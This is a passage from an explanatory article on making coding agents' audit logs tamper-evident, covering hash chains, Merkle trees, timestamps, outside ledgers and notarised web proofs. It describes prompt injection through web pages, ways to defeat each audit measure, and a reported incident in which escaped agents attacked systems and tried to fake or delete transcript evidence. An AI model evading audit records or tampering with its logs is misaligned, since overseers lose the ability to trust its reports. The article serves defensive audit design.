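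For these reasons, a later visit cannot establish what the shop's agent received. An investigator who opens the page in a browser gets the browser's version. Giving the agent's name may not produce the agent's version, because the site may also check the network address or may have changed its rules since October. A public archive may also receive different content, which Aturban and colleagues list among the known threats. A copy made when the agent read the page comes from the response the agent received.

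That copy doesn't show what a person would have seen at the same moment. To capture this, the harness would also have to fetch the page as a browser, more than once, to rule out ordinary variation between fetches. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services answering questions from the web also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

### Caches and audit copies

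An ordinary web cache saves time by storing a copy of each page under its address, but it replaces the copy when a newer version arrives and may delete it to free space. An audit copy has to stay unchanged for as long as the records that refer to it exist. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a cache that comes closer to this. When an agent's click changes the page, the cache saves the new state under a separate address and keeps the old one. This is meant to let the agent return to earlier pages during a task, whereas an investigator may need them months later.

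A cache can still supply an audit trail if the harness copies each page to permanent storage when the agent reads it. The read record must then include both when the cache fetched the page and when the agent read it, since these may be weeks apart.

### Codex's search modes

Codex has a cache of this kind for web search, but OpenAI runs it. OpenAI's *Config basics* describes the cached, live and disabled modes. *Indexed Web Search*, an article on Daniel Vaughan's website, describes the indexed mode, which was added in version 0.142.0 in June 2026.

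| Mode | Search results | Opening pages |
|---|---|---|
| Cached (default) | From an index that OpenAI maintains | No live pages |
| Indexed | From a live search | Only addresses that OpenAI's server approves |
| Live | From a live search | Any page |
| Disabled | None | None |

Codex switches to live search by default when the user gives it full access to the machine. Developers who build their own agent on OpenAI's Responses API also get live search unless they turn it off, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

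Cached search reduces the risk of prompt injection from live pages. An attacker who plants text on a page today cannot reach the agent through the cache until OpenAI indexes the new version. The site also receives no request from the agent, so it cannot tailor a page to that visit. OpenAI still advises users to treat cached results as untrusted, since a page may have contained harmful text when it was indexed. A site can also target the crawler. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a client using the name of OpenAI's search crawler received altered pages on 4.4% of sites. Indexed mode gives fresher results, but their snippets can also contain injected instructions.

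OpenAI's documentation does not mention a stored page, hash or capture date for any of these modes. The Responses API lists the searches and the pages opened, and on request it adds the address of every source the model consulted. Codex can export a log of its activity, but each tool result entry contains only a snippet of the output, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. For a similar cached search in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not include the time they were cached, and recommends other sources for "audit-grade evidence".

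The shop's agent might have read the documentation page through cached search in October, after the maintainers removed the advice from the live site in August. The missing date could then lead the investigators to conclude wrongly that the site was still publishing the advice in October.

The shop could avoid this by using cached search only to find addresses. Its own program would then fetch each page, store a dated copy and pass the text to the agent. But each fetch is a live visit, so the shop would lose the cache's protection for that page.

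## Proving when a record was made and that it has not changed

An investigator can check a stored copy against the hash in its read record, unless somebody has changed both. When the disabled certificate check came to light, anyone with write access to the shop's audit trail could have deleted the advice from the stored page and replaced the hash in the record with one computed from the altered page. To make such a change detectable, the log's writer has to link the records to one another and give an outsider at least one hash from the log.

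### Linking the records

In a hash chain, the program that writes the log computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is record number i, `H` is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars join the inputs end to end. For the first record, the program uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

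Suppose the shop's log has three records, which show that the agent read the instruction file (`r_1`), read the documentation page (`r_2`) and changed the payment settings (`r_3`). Somebody later alters `r_2` so that it points to a version of the page without the advice. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Hash | Stored in the log | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
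| `h_1` | `3fa2c810` | `3fa2c810` |
| `h_2` | `90be41d7` | `0c77a9e4` |
| `h_3` | `e61d5f2a` | `b8135c06` |

An investigator who recomputes the hashes from the start finds the first mismatch at `h_2`. If the culprit also replaces the stored `h_2`, the mismatch moves to `h_3`, which depends on it. To hide the edit, the culprit has to replace every hash from `h_2` to the end of the log. Swapping two records or removing one from the middle also causes a mismatch.

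### What a chain cannot reveal

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited, deleted and swapped records at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000. A hash chain detected every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no later record contained that record's hash.

For the same reason, checking a chain does not show whether somebody has cut off its end. If somebody deletes `r_3` from the shop's log, the first two records still pass every check, and the run appears to have changed nothing.

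The simulated attacker left the later hashes alone, but a real one with write access could recompute them. Rewriting all 10,000 records would take about half a second at the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, about 48 microseconds per record, and the new chain would pass every check. A digital signature stops anyone who lacks the signing key from doing this, but the log's own writer has the key. Whoever holds that key can produce a false history that is consistent throughout, which Arslan (2026) lists among the attacks that *Janus*, a system for recording agents' decisions, does not prevent. A hash chain or signature that the log's own writer computes therefore protects the log from other people, but not from the writer or from an attacker who has taken over the writer's computer.

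The writer can also keep two chains that share their first records and then diverge. If the shop showed one to its insurer and the other to the agent's vendor, each would find its log valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried such split views at ten positions, and checking the chain revealed none of them.

An outsider who already holds the newest hash can detect whether the log has been shortened or rewritten, because its last hash will no longer match. If the insurer and the vendor both check their copies against that hash, they can also detect a split view, in which they have been given different versions of the log.

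### Merkle trees and short proofs

To prove to the documentation's maintainers that a chained log includes a record of their page, the shop would have to give them every later record too, because the maintainers need all of them to compute the last hash. A Merkle tree lets the shop prove this without sharing the later records.

With four records, the program hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then computes H(a || b) and H(c || d), and hashes those two results together to get the root. The shop can prove to the maintainers that the third record belongs to the tree without showing them the other three. It gives them the third record, d and H(a || b). The maintainers hash the record to get c, compute H(c || d), hash H(a || b) together with that result, and compare the final hash with the root.

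Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. With a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes.

A tree can also show that a log has only grown. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log whose untrusted keeper must prove to auditors that a given event is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with what they saw before. For the second proof, an auditor keeps an old root, and the keeper supplies a few hashes from which the auditor can compute both the old root and the new one. If the keeper has changed an old record, the keeper cannot supply such hashes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second, but they stress that the method depends on auditors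 asking for the proofs.

In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adding Merkle trees exposed edits and deletions at the end of the log that the chain had missed. The trees caught them because the recorder had computed a root before the tampering. An attacker who could also replace that root would have gone unnoticed, so the root needs to be stored off the machine.

### Timestamps from outside

In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a service that dates documents without seeing them. A client sends the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate containing the time, the hash and data from the previous client's certificate, and later tells the client who came next. To back-date a document, a dishonest service would have to fit a new certificate between two that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta aimed to make false dates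 infeasible "even with the collusion of a time-stamping service". Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combined many requests in a tree, so that publishing a single root dates all of them.

The most common method today, the internet standard RFC 3161, is simpler but requires more trust. A client sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs both and returns a token that anyone with the authority's public key can check. The shop could get a token for the last hash of each run. However, someone who stole the authority's key could issue tokens with any date, and nothing in the tokens would reveal the forgery.

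A transparency log replaces part of that trust with public inspection. In Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, log operators publish the certificates used to authenticate websites, so that site owners can notice any they never requested. An operator adds each certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the root. If the operator shows different trees to two people, it has signed two roots that no consistency proof can reconcile, but the two people have to compare their roots to find out.

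OpenTimestamps and Chainpoint instead link a document's hash to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. To back-date an entry, an attacker would have to replace an old block and all the blocks after it. The dates are rough because whoever makes a Bitcoin block sets its time, and the network tolerates errors of an hour or more. That is accurate enough to place the shop's record before November, but not to put the events of a ten-minute run in order.

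### What a timestamp proves

Suppose the shop obtained a token for the last hash of its log at 14:10 UTC on 14 October, eight minutes after the agent read the page. The token proves that the hash existed no later than 14:10. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) uses the same wording for blockchain anchors. Since nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash, the records also existed by 14:10, and so did the page text whose hash they contain. So nobody can have added the advice to the stored copy in November, after the setting came to light.

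The token doesn't prove when the agent read the page. The harness could have fetched the page a week earlier, or written the record without fetching anything. The token also doesn't show that the text came from the documentation site or that the advice was sound.

A timestamp token also doesn't show that the log was the only one. The shop could get tokens for two logs on the same day, one with the advice and one without, and later produce whichever suited it. The authority wouldn't notice because it sees only hashes. To rule this out, the shop has to agree in advance where it will record its hashes, and others must be able to see every entry it makes there.

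### Setting an earliest time

A timestamp gives only the latest time at which a record could have been made. Establishing the earliest time requires the record to contain something that nobody could have known before then, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta pointed out. A photograph of someone holding today's newspaper works the same way.

The shop's harness could put the hash of the newest Bitcoin block in the first record of each run. If that block appeared at 14:00, nobody could have written the record earlier. Every later hash in the chain depends on the first one, so the harness must have computed them all after 14:00. Together with the 14:10 token, this shows that the whole log was made within ten minutes, apart from any error in the block's time.

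These limits apply to the record, not the document, because a harness can put a three-month-old cached page into a record it wrote a second ago. The value must also come from outside the harness, because a random number the harness produces could have been generated at any time.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. For each tool call, the prototype writes a record that includes the action the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, and the sources the agent had retrieved, with their hashes. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, which varies between providers and which some may forbid customers to log.

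After every 100 records, in the main set-up, the program builds a Merkle tree and links its root, `M_t`, to the previous batch:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

It sends the 32-byte result to a small program on the blockchain. The records' contents stay with the operator, who must store them. If an entire batch disappears, the next value no longer matches.

At the median, a record took 48 microseconds to write and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took far longer, about 30 milliseconds, though a finished product could do this in the background. With anchoring, the system detected all ten split views that the chain and trees alone had missed.

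Most of these tests used simulated events, and Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the blockchain with a time-stamping authority or a transparency log. They argue that a blockchain is the only one of the three that needs no prior agreement between the parties to a dispute. That seems too strong, because in their own design a verifier must first learn which blockchain address belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes this separately. An operator who secretly used two addresses could anchor two versions of a log and later reveal only one. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides accept it. The shop mainly wants to show that nobody wrote its log after the incident, so a token from an established authority would probably be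 enough.

### The gap between anchors

Until the next hash is sent off the machine, anyone who controls the recorder can still change recent records and recompute the chain. Suppose the shop anchors its log at 14:00 and 14:30. The agent reads the page at 14:02, and an attacker edits the record at 14:20. The 14:30 anchor then covers the edited version. If the log is an ordinary file that the agent's shell commands can reach, as in K-Dense BYOK, a prompt injection could lead the agent to make the edit itself.

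Anchoring more often narrows the gap but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees (gas) for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated prices for 100,000 records at one per second. The last column is for a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Records per anchor | Gap | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
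| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Coding agents don't produce records at a steady rate. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. The runs contained only 38 events in total. At that average, a batch of 100 events would not fill until the fourteenth run, perhaps days later. A team would do better to anchor at the end of every run, and every minute or so during long ones.

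An operator can also delay an anchor to gain time to change the records, so someone outside has to watch for late anchors. The link between batches exposes a missing batch, but neither the link nor an anchor can reveal a tool call that bypassed the recorder.

### Order and selection

Agents have tried to tamper with their records. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence.

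In response, Brömme proposes a "black box" outside the agents' reach. A program captures an event, puts it in canonical form, hashes it and anchors the hash. It then issues a certificate with the details a later verifier will need. The paper describes an architecture but reports no measurements. Brömme notes that such a system could not have stopped the agents' messages, but would have made those already captured and anchored harder to rewrite.

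If several agents anchor their own records, the order on the blockchain may reflect fees or network delays instead of the order in which the agents did the work. Brömme therefore wants a controller to number the events and link them by hash before anchoring them. The shop would need this if two sub-agents read pages at the same time. The numbers would still show only the order in which the controller received the events, not whether one caused another.

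To limit costs and protect privacy, Brömme would immediately anchor high-impact events, such as human approvals and data transfers, and leave routine messages for periodic batches. A documentation page would look routine when the agent reads it, because its importance emerges only later. Records of what the agent read should therefore go into every batch. This barely raises the cost of anchoring, because a Merkle root is the same size however many records it covers.

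### Storing evidence before acting

If a harness acts first and writes the record afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves an action without a record. Janus, which Arslan built for agents that handle payments, stores the proposed action and the decision to allow it in a signed hash chain before letting the action take effect. For tools that an agent reaches through MCP, a proxy holds back the call until the record is saved to disk. With Janus's Python library, the agent's own program carries out the action, so that program could ignore a refusal.

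A coding harness could apply the same rule to reading by saving the page and its read record before passing the text to the model. A crash then could not leave a commit whose sources were missing from the log. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a standard record for decisions made before an action.

Arslan tested the rule by deliberately killing programs. In one 72-hour test, the log writer crashed and recovered 81,033 times without damaging the log. The median wait for a stored decision was 5.39 milliseconds for one step at a time on an empty log, and 13.46 milliseconds for eight at once on a fuller one. These times may be too low, because the virtual disk could have confirmed a write before the data was safe. Checking a log of 100 million records took just over four minutes.

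In another test, Arslan killed the main process while it was writing and switched to a second process, which ran on the same computer and kept a copy of the log. One in 40 confirmed writes was missing from the end of the copy, yet the log still passed verification. Janus can detect a shortened log if the auditor has a signed list of its contents or got the latest hash from elsewhere. Arslan has designed outside anchoring but has not built it.

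A program can also have a fault even when its log is intact. While preparing the experiments, Arslan found that Janus could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 towards a payment of 1,000,000, although the system had passed its own audit. The log was unaltered, but the program had not tied the approval to the exact proposal. A developer's approval of an agent's commit likewise needs to identify the exact commit, for instance by including its hash.

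### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a general design for transparency logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published in June as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard.

In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about software or another product. A transparency service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service must not change, delete or reorder entries, and everyone with access must see the same sequence. The statement can contain a hash in place of a large or sensitive document, so the shop could register the last hash of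 each run and keep its own log private.

Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which issuers signed them. Because an issuer can register some statements and hold back others, Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. If the shop applied this advice to its own code, it would refuse any agent's commit whose log had no receipt.

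Several drafts try to define a record for AI agents, which RFC 9943 doesn't do. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering chained records of an agent's actions with a transparency service, to expose split views and records missing from the end of a chain. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers whole conversations, including tool calls, which comes closest to a record of what a coding agent read. These are proposals by individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Work continues, with the seventh version of *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) dated 24 November 2026.

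### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON log format for agents of all kinds. It too is an individual draft without IETF endorsement. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it or the IETF advances it.

Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous record in canonical form, and may include an RFC 3161 timestamp token. A closing record contains the number of records and a single hash computed from all the links in the chain. The operator can give this hash to an outsider. If a run ends without a closing record, monitoring software should add one and mark the run as crashed. Someone could therefore cut off the end of a log and make the loss look like a crash, unless an outsider holds a hash from later in the log.

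The format also allows deletions, for example when a person asks a company to erase personal data. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason and the original record's hash, so the rest of the chain can still pass verification. A reader can see that a record is missing but can't tell whether the stated reason is genuine. An operator removing the shop's documentation page could enter a privacy request as the reason. An earlier anchor could confirm only the deleted record's hash.

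Sharif's records contain hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs, not the text itself, so the shop would have to keep its stored copies in a separate system. When an agent splits its work, each branch gets its own chain. The main log must include the branch's ID but need not include its final hash, so somebody could rewrite a sub-agent's log without breaking the main chain. To prevent this, the shop can have the harness add the last hash of the sub-agent's log to the main log when the sub-agent delivers its report.

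## Who writes the record, and why that decides its worth

A hash chain and an outside timestamp can show that nobody has changed a log since a given time, but not that the log was accurate when the harness wrote it. Suppose a bug made the shop's harness log an older version of the documentation page that lacked the advice to turn off certificate checking. The harness would hash that version, add the record to its chain and get a timestamp for it. Every check would pass, and the investigators would conclude that the agent never saw the advice.

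*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "seal" for a hash chain or signature that a harness computes over its own log. The paper calls a log with no other support hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what it did.

### Valid seals on false logs

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain is worth by adding one to aider, an open-source coding agent, and modifying aider to write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a statement the model had never made, that all the tests passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider computed each hash from whatever it had written.

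Dai and colleagues also looked for better protection in sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the framework computed itself, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found that none passed. The main human check covered other features, so this result rests largely on the two models. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

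Logs can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several calls at once, or added an argument that SWE-agent didn't recognise, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. As a result, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, across 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of these, so the model read no documents through them, but the rejection messages entered its context and are missing from the logs too.

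The gaps depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, only 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs were misleading. A team that switches models could therefore start losing log entries without changing its harness.

### What readers notice

Careful reading does not reliably catch a false log. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs from five harnesses and made a copy of each with one entry removed, rewritten or added. Three models and a panel of people then judged each log without seeing its counterpart, though they could see the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes.

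| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but its false alarms would make it hard to use. If 10 of 1,000 logs were altered, it would flag eight or nine of them along with more than 400 unaltered ones.

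These rates apply to fairly careful forgeries. Dai and colleagues repaired their forging script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked it in 61% of pairs.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude did much better with the invented test report, flagging it in all 14 logs. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the faithful logs. If the shop's harness had failed to log the documentation page, a reader would probably not notice.

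The models also overestimated the support for their own answers. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and identify those that rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude put 87% of its passages in that group, while a fixed rule put 69% there. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The shop could use a model to find relevant passages in a log, but should not rely on it to judge how well the log supports its answers.

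### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an outside ledger, a second account of the run that the harness doesn't write. K-Dense BYOK keeps its log away from the model, but the program that runs the agent also writes the log. Separate recorders write the outside ledger at the two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and another recorder on the computer where the agent works logs each program that starts and each file that changes. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its newest entry.

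After the run, a program splits the harness's log into pieces, such as a model reply, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It then compares the log with the ledger to find pieces that the harness left out, which appear only in the ledger, and pieces that it invented or altered, which appear only in the log. Some mismatches are harmless, such as when the harness logs a final tool output that it never sends to the model. The rules exempt these cases by position and type, never by wording.

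If the shop's harness had logged the wrong version of the documentation page, the ledger would still hold the text the harness sent to the model. Comparing the two would show that the real text was missing from the log and that the logged version was unsupported by the ledger.

| Logs tested | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
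| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 64 of 66 is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues fixed all their rules and exemptions before those runs. The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs is less convincing, because they wrote some of the exemptions after reading some of those logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The 52 of 56 also includes a correction, because the original scoring script could not read one harness's exported database properly and found only three of that harness's eight omissions. The same check found all eight once the export was decoded.

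The program also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent, not false alarms. The rules were still strict enough to detect mismatched records. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged all 199.

They then gave a model the rules and the ledger's entries, and had it try to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The program caught all 65 entries that contained new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry support only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine logs from one harness.

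### When the model receives the false version too

A harness could also give the model false information, so that the log and the recorded model traffic match. Dai and colleagues built a harness that, in 11 runs, replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The recorded traffic contained the false result, but the recorder on the agent's computer had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Checking the exit codes exposed all 11 false results and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsified results.

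If a shop's harness inserted advice into a documentation page before passing it to the model, the log, the ledger and the model provider's records would all contain the altered page. They would correctly show what the model read, but wrongly attribute the advice to the documentation site. To detect this, the shop would need a copy of the site's response captured before it reached the harness, for example by a decrypting proxy.

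Dai and colleagues describe other limits. Their program does not check the prompts that the harness writes, which can include instruction files. The proxy would have copied the shop's instruction file as part of a request, but the program would not detect a false version in the log. The program also cannot check the text of a final tool output that never goes back to the model. The tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

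The method also depends on isolating the harness so that it can't reach the model by another route or write to the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the harness's only way onto the network, and no outside connection succeeded.

The largest remaining weakness is that the operator runs the ledger and can rewrite it. The operator could still use the ledger to catch a faulty harness, but an insurer would have to trust that the operator hadn't altered it.

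### The model provider's copy

The model provider receives every request, so it can hold a copy that the shop cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each one matched the ledger byte for byte. For two streaming harnesses tested later, OpenAI returned only 72% and 74% of the calls, but every copy it returned matched the ledger.

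Anyone who relies on these copies has to trust the provider to keep and return them unchanged. The shop and the provider could replace them together. The provider may also have a stake in a dispute over the record, since the company that supplies the model often makes the harness too. OpenAI, for example, makes Codex, so its copy would not be independent evidence of whether Codex logged a page correctly.

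Dai and colleagues fetched their copies within 24 hours of the calls. The shop should likewise retrieve its copies soon after each run instead of waiting for an incident, because the provider may no longer have them a month later. The comparison covered only data that passed through the proxy, so it doesn't show whether a provider also keeps the results of searches it runs on its own servers, such as the shop's two snippets.

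### Halo-record and its witness

Many companies use agents that a vendor runs, so they have no access to the harness. Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, lets the vendor give customers a log they can check. The vendor installs it inside the agent, where it writes each tool call, model call and approval to a hash-chained file. Customers receive a report and can verify the chain without a secret key.

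According to halo-record's own documentation, the vendor could rewrite the chain unless a witness outside the vendor's control stores the number of records and the newest hash at regular intervals. The project's slogan, "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", is true only with such a witness. A customer can act as the witness or use one it trusts.

The witness can detect the removal of records it has already counted, but not an action that the vendor never recorded, so the documentation's claim that a witness proves completeness is too strong. The vendor can leave out or invent a record on its own, but it needs the witness's cooperation to remove an old one unnoticed.

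The shop could use Halo-record, which has an adapter for Claude Code, but it would still need its own copies of the documents because Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw inputs. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes Kuan as saying adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service.

### Attested hardware

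Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot normally read or change. The processor hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a key that only the chip should hold. An outsider can then compare the hash with that of a version somebody has reviewed. This is called remote attestation. According to *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), remote attestation can attach to each record a verifiable claim about what software was running and in what configuration.

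For the shop, attestation could show that an unmodified harness wrote the log, but not that the harness works correctly. On attested hardware, SWE-agent would still drop the same tool calls, and its logs would carry valid attestations. Attesting the outside recorder would make more sense. Excluding the rules for each log format, Dai and colleagues' recorders and database checks take up about 230 lines of code, far fewer than a whole harness, so a reviewer could read them all.

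An outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. A manufacturer working with the operator could sign a false attestation, and an operator who extracted the key through a hardware flaw could sign one alone.

### Proofs that a page came from a given server

The shop may want to convince the documentation site's maintainers that their server sent the advice. A saved copy of the page is weak evidence, even though the connection was encrypted. In an ordinary HTTPS connection, the server proves its identity at the start but then protects the page with keys that the client also holds, so the client could use them to produce a false transcript.

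A web proof brings in a third party, called a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how this could support agents' records:

1. The client and the notary open the connection together. Each holds part of the client's secret keys, and neither can complete the session alone.
2. The client sends its request and receives the page. The notary helps with the encryption but cannot read the content.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which works like a hash in fixing its contents.
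4. The client later shows somebody all or part of the transcript, and that person checks it against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

TLSNotary is an open-source tool for making such proofs. It works without the support or knowledge of the website's operator, according to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*. But the shop can't make a proof afterwards, so its harness would have to fetch the page through TLSNotary.

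Anyone checking the proof has to trust the notary, because a client and a notary working together could forge a page. TLSNotary (2023) suggests requiring proofs from several notaries, so that a forgery would need all of them to cooperate. Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications*, identify such collusion as a weakness of existing methods and propose a protocol to reduce it.

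TLSNotary is still in beta. Its developers introduced a faster proxy mode in April 2026, according to its website. In this mode, the notary relays the connection but doesn't take part in the encryption. PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, says in its roadmap that this requires more trust. In May 2026, the roadmap listed full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of web encryption, as paused, so TLSNotary may not work with a documentation site that accepts only TLS 1.3. PSE planned a production-ready release for the second half of the year.

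Even a valid proof shows only what the server sent over that connection. The shop would still need the request sent to the model as evidence that the advice entered the context.

### Custody outside the operator's control

Several proposals at the IETF would have someone other than the agent's operator keep the log. Emirdag's draft requires an independent custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian must reject any record that is out of sequence or arrives more than 300 seconds after capture. Under the draft, the guarantees are void if the same organisation is both operator and custodian. The draft also says that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent or suppress evidence if auditors rely only on that custodian's receipts.

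An attacker who takes over the recording software can omit a record without leaving a gap in the sequence numbers. If the attacker stops the software before it numbers a record, the next record takes that number. The draft's argument that a gap would reveal a missing record is therefore too optimistic.

The format also suits payments and contracts better than reading. It requires a record for each "material action", such as a transfer of money or access to regulated data. Opening a public documentation page would not normally count, but the page could still appear in the record of a later action, because a record can list tool calls with hashes of their outputs. The April version was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

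Another individual IETF draft assumes that the organisation keeping the log may itself be dishonest. Independent witnesses check that each new version of the log is consistent with the last, sign it, and publish their signatures where the organisation cannot remove them.

Kühlewind and Birkholz instead have every party record its own part. The user's software records the request, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records what it received and did. Shared identifiers link the records. The documentation site could keep its own record of the visit, and investigators could compare it with the shop's. This would help detect a harness that alters a page before passing it on, provided the site's record includes the page or its hash.

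However, the design depends on the site keeping such records, and a small documentation project has little reason to do so. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that they cannot solve refusal to record by a service or collusion between all the parties. They also let the agent's host keep the records if it registers them in a transparency log, but the host could still register a false record.

None of these drafts is a standard. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an August draft, compares itself with seven other proposals for agent records, including Emirdag's. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) asked the IETF in May to hold a session on the subject, and the IETF declined in July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September.

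### When the harness's own log is enough

Most teams that investigate a strange commit are looking for a mistake and have no reason to suspect a lie, so the harness's own log is usually good enough. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with the ledger and found that only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The logs also helped the three models identify the fault the agent had worked on, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs with a log and 17% or less with the final code alone.

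Sealing the record and giving an outsider the last hash takes little effort and adds protection against later tampering. In the shop's case, the record was probably accurate when the harness wrote it, because nobody yet knew that the page would matter. This reasoning fails if the harness has a bug, or if a prompt injection led the agent to interfere with the log during the run.

The shop could start by automatically comparing the harness's log with a gateway's. This would reveal many of the harness's mistakes, even though the shop controls both records. An outsider's copy becomes worth the effort when somebody has a reason to doubt the shop. For example, if the shop blames the documentation's maintainers, they could reasonably ask for evidence that the shop could not have written by itself.

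## Tying a commit to the documents read before it

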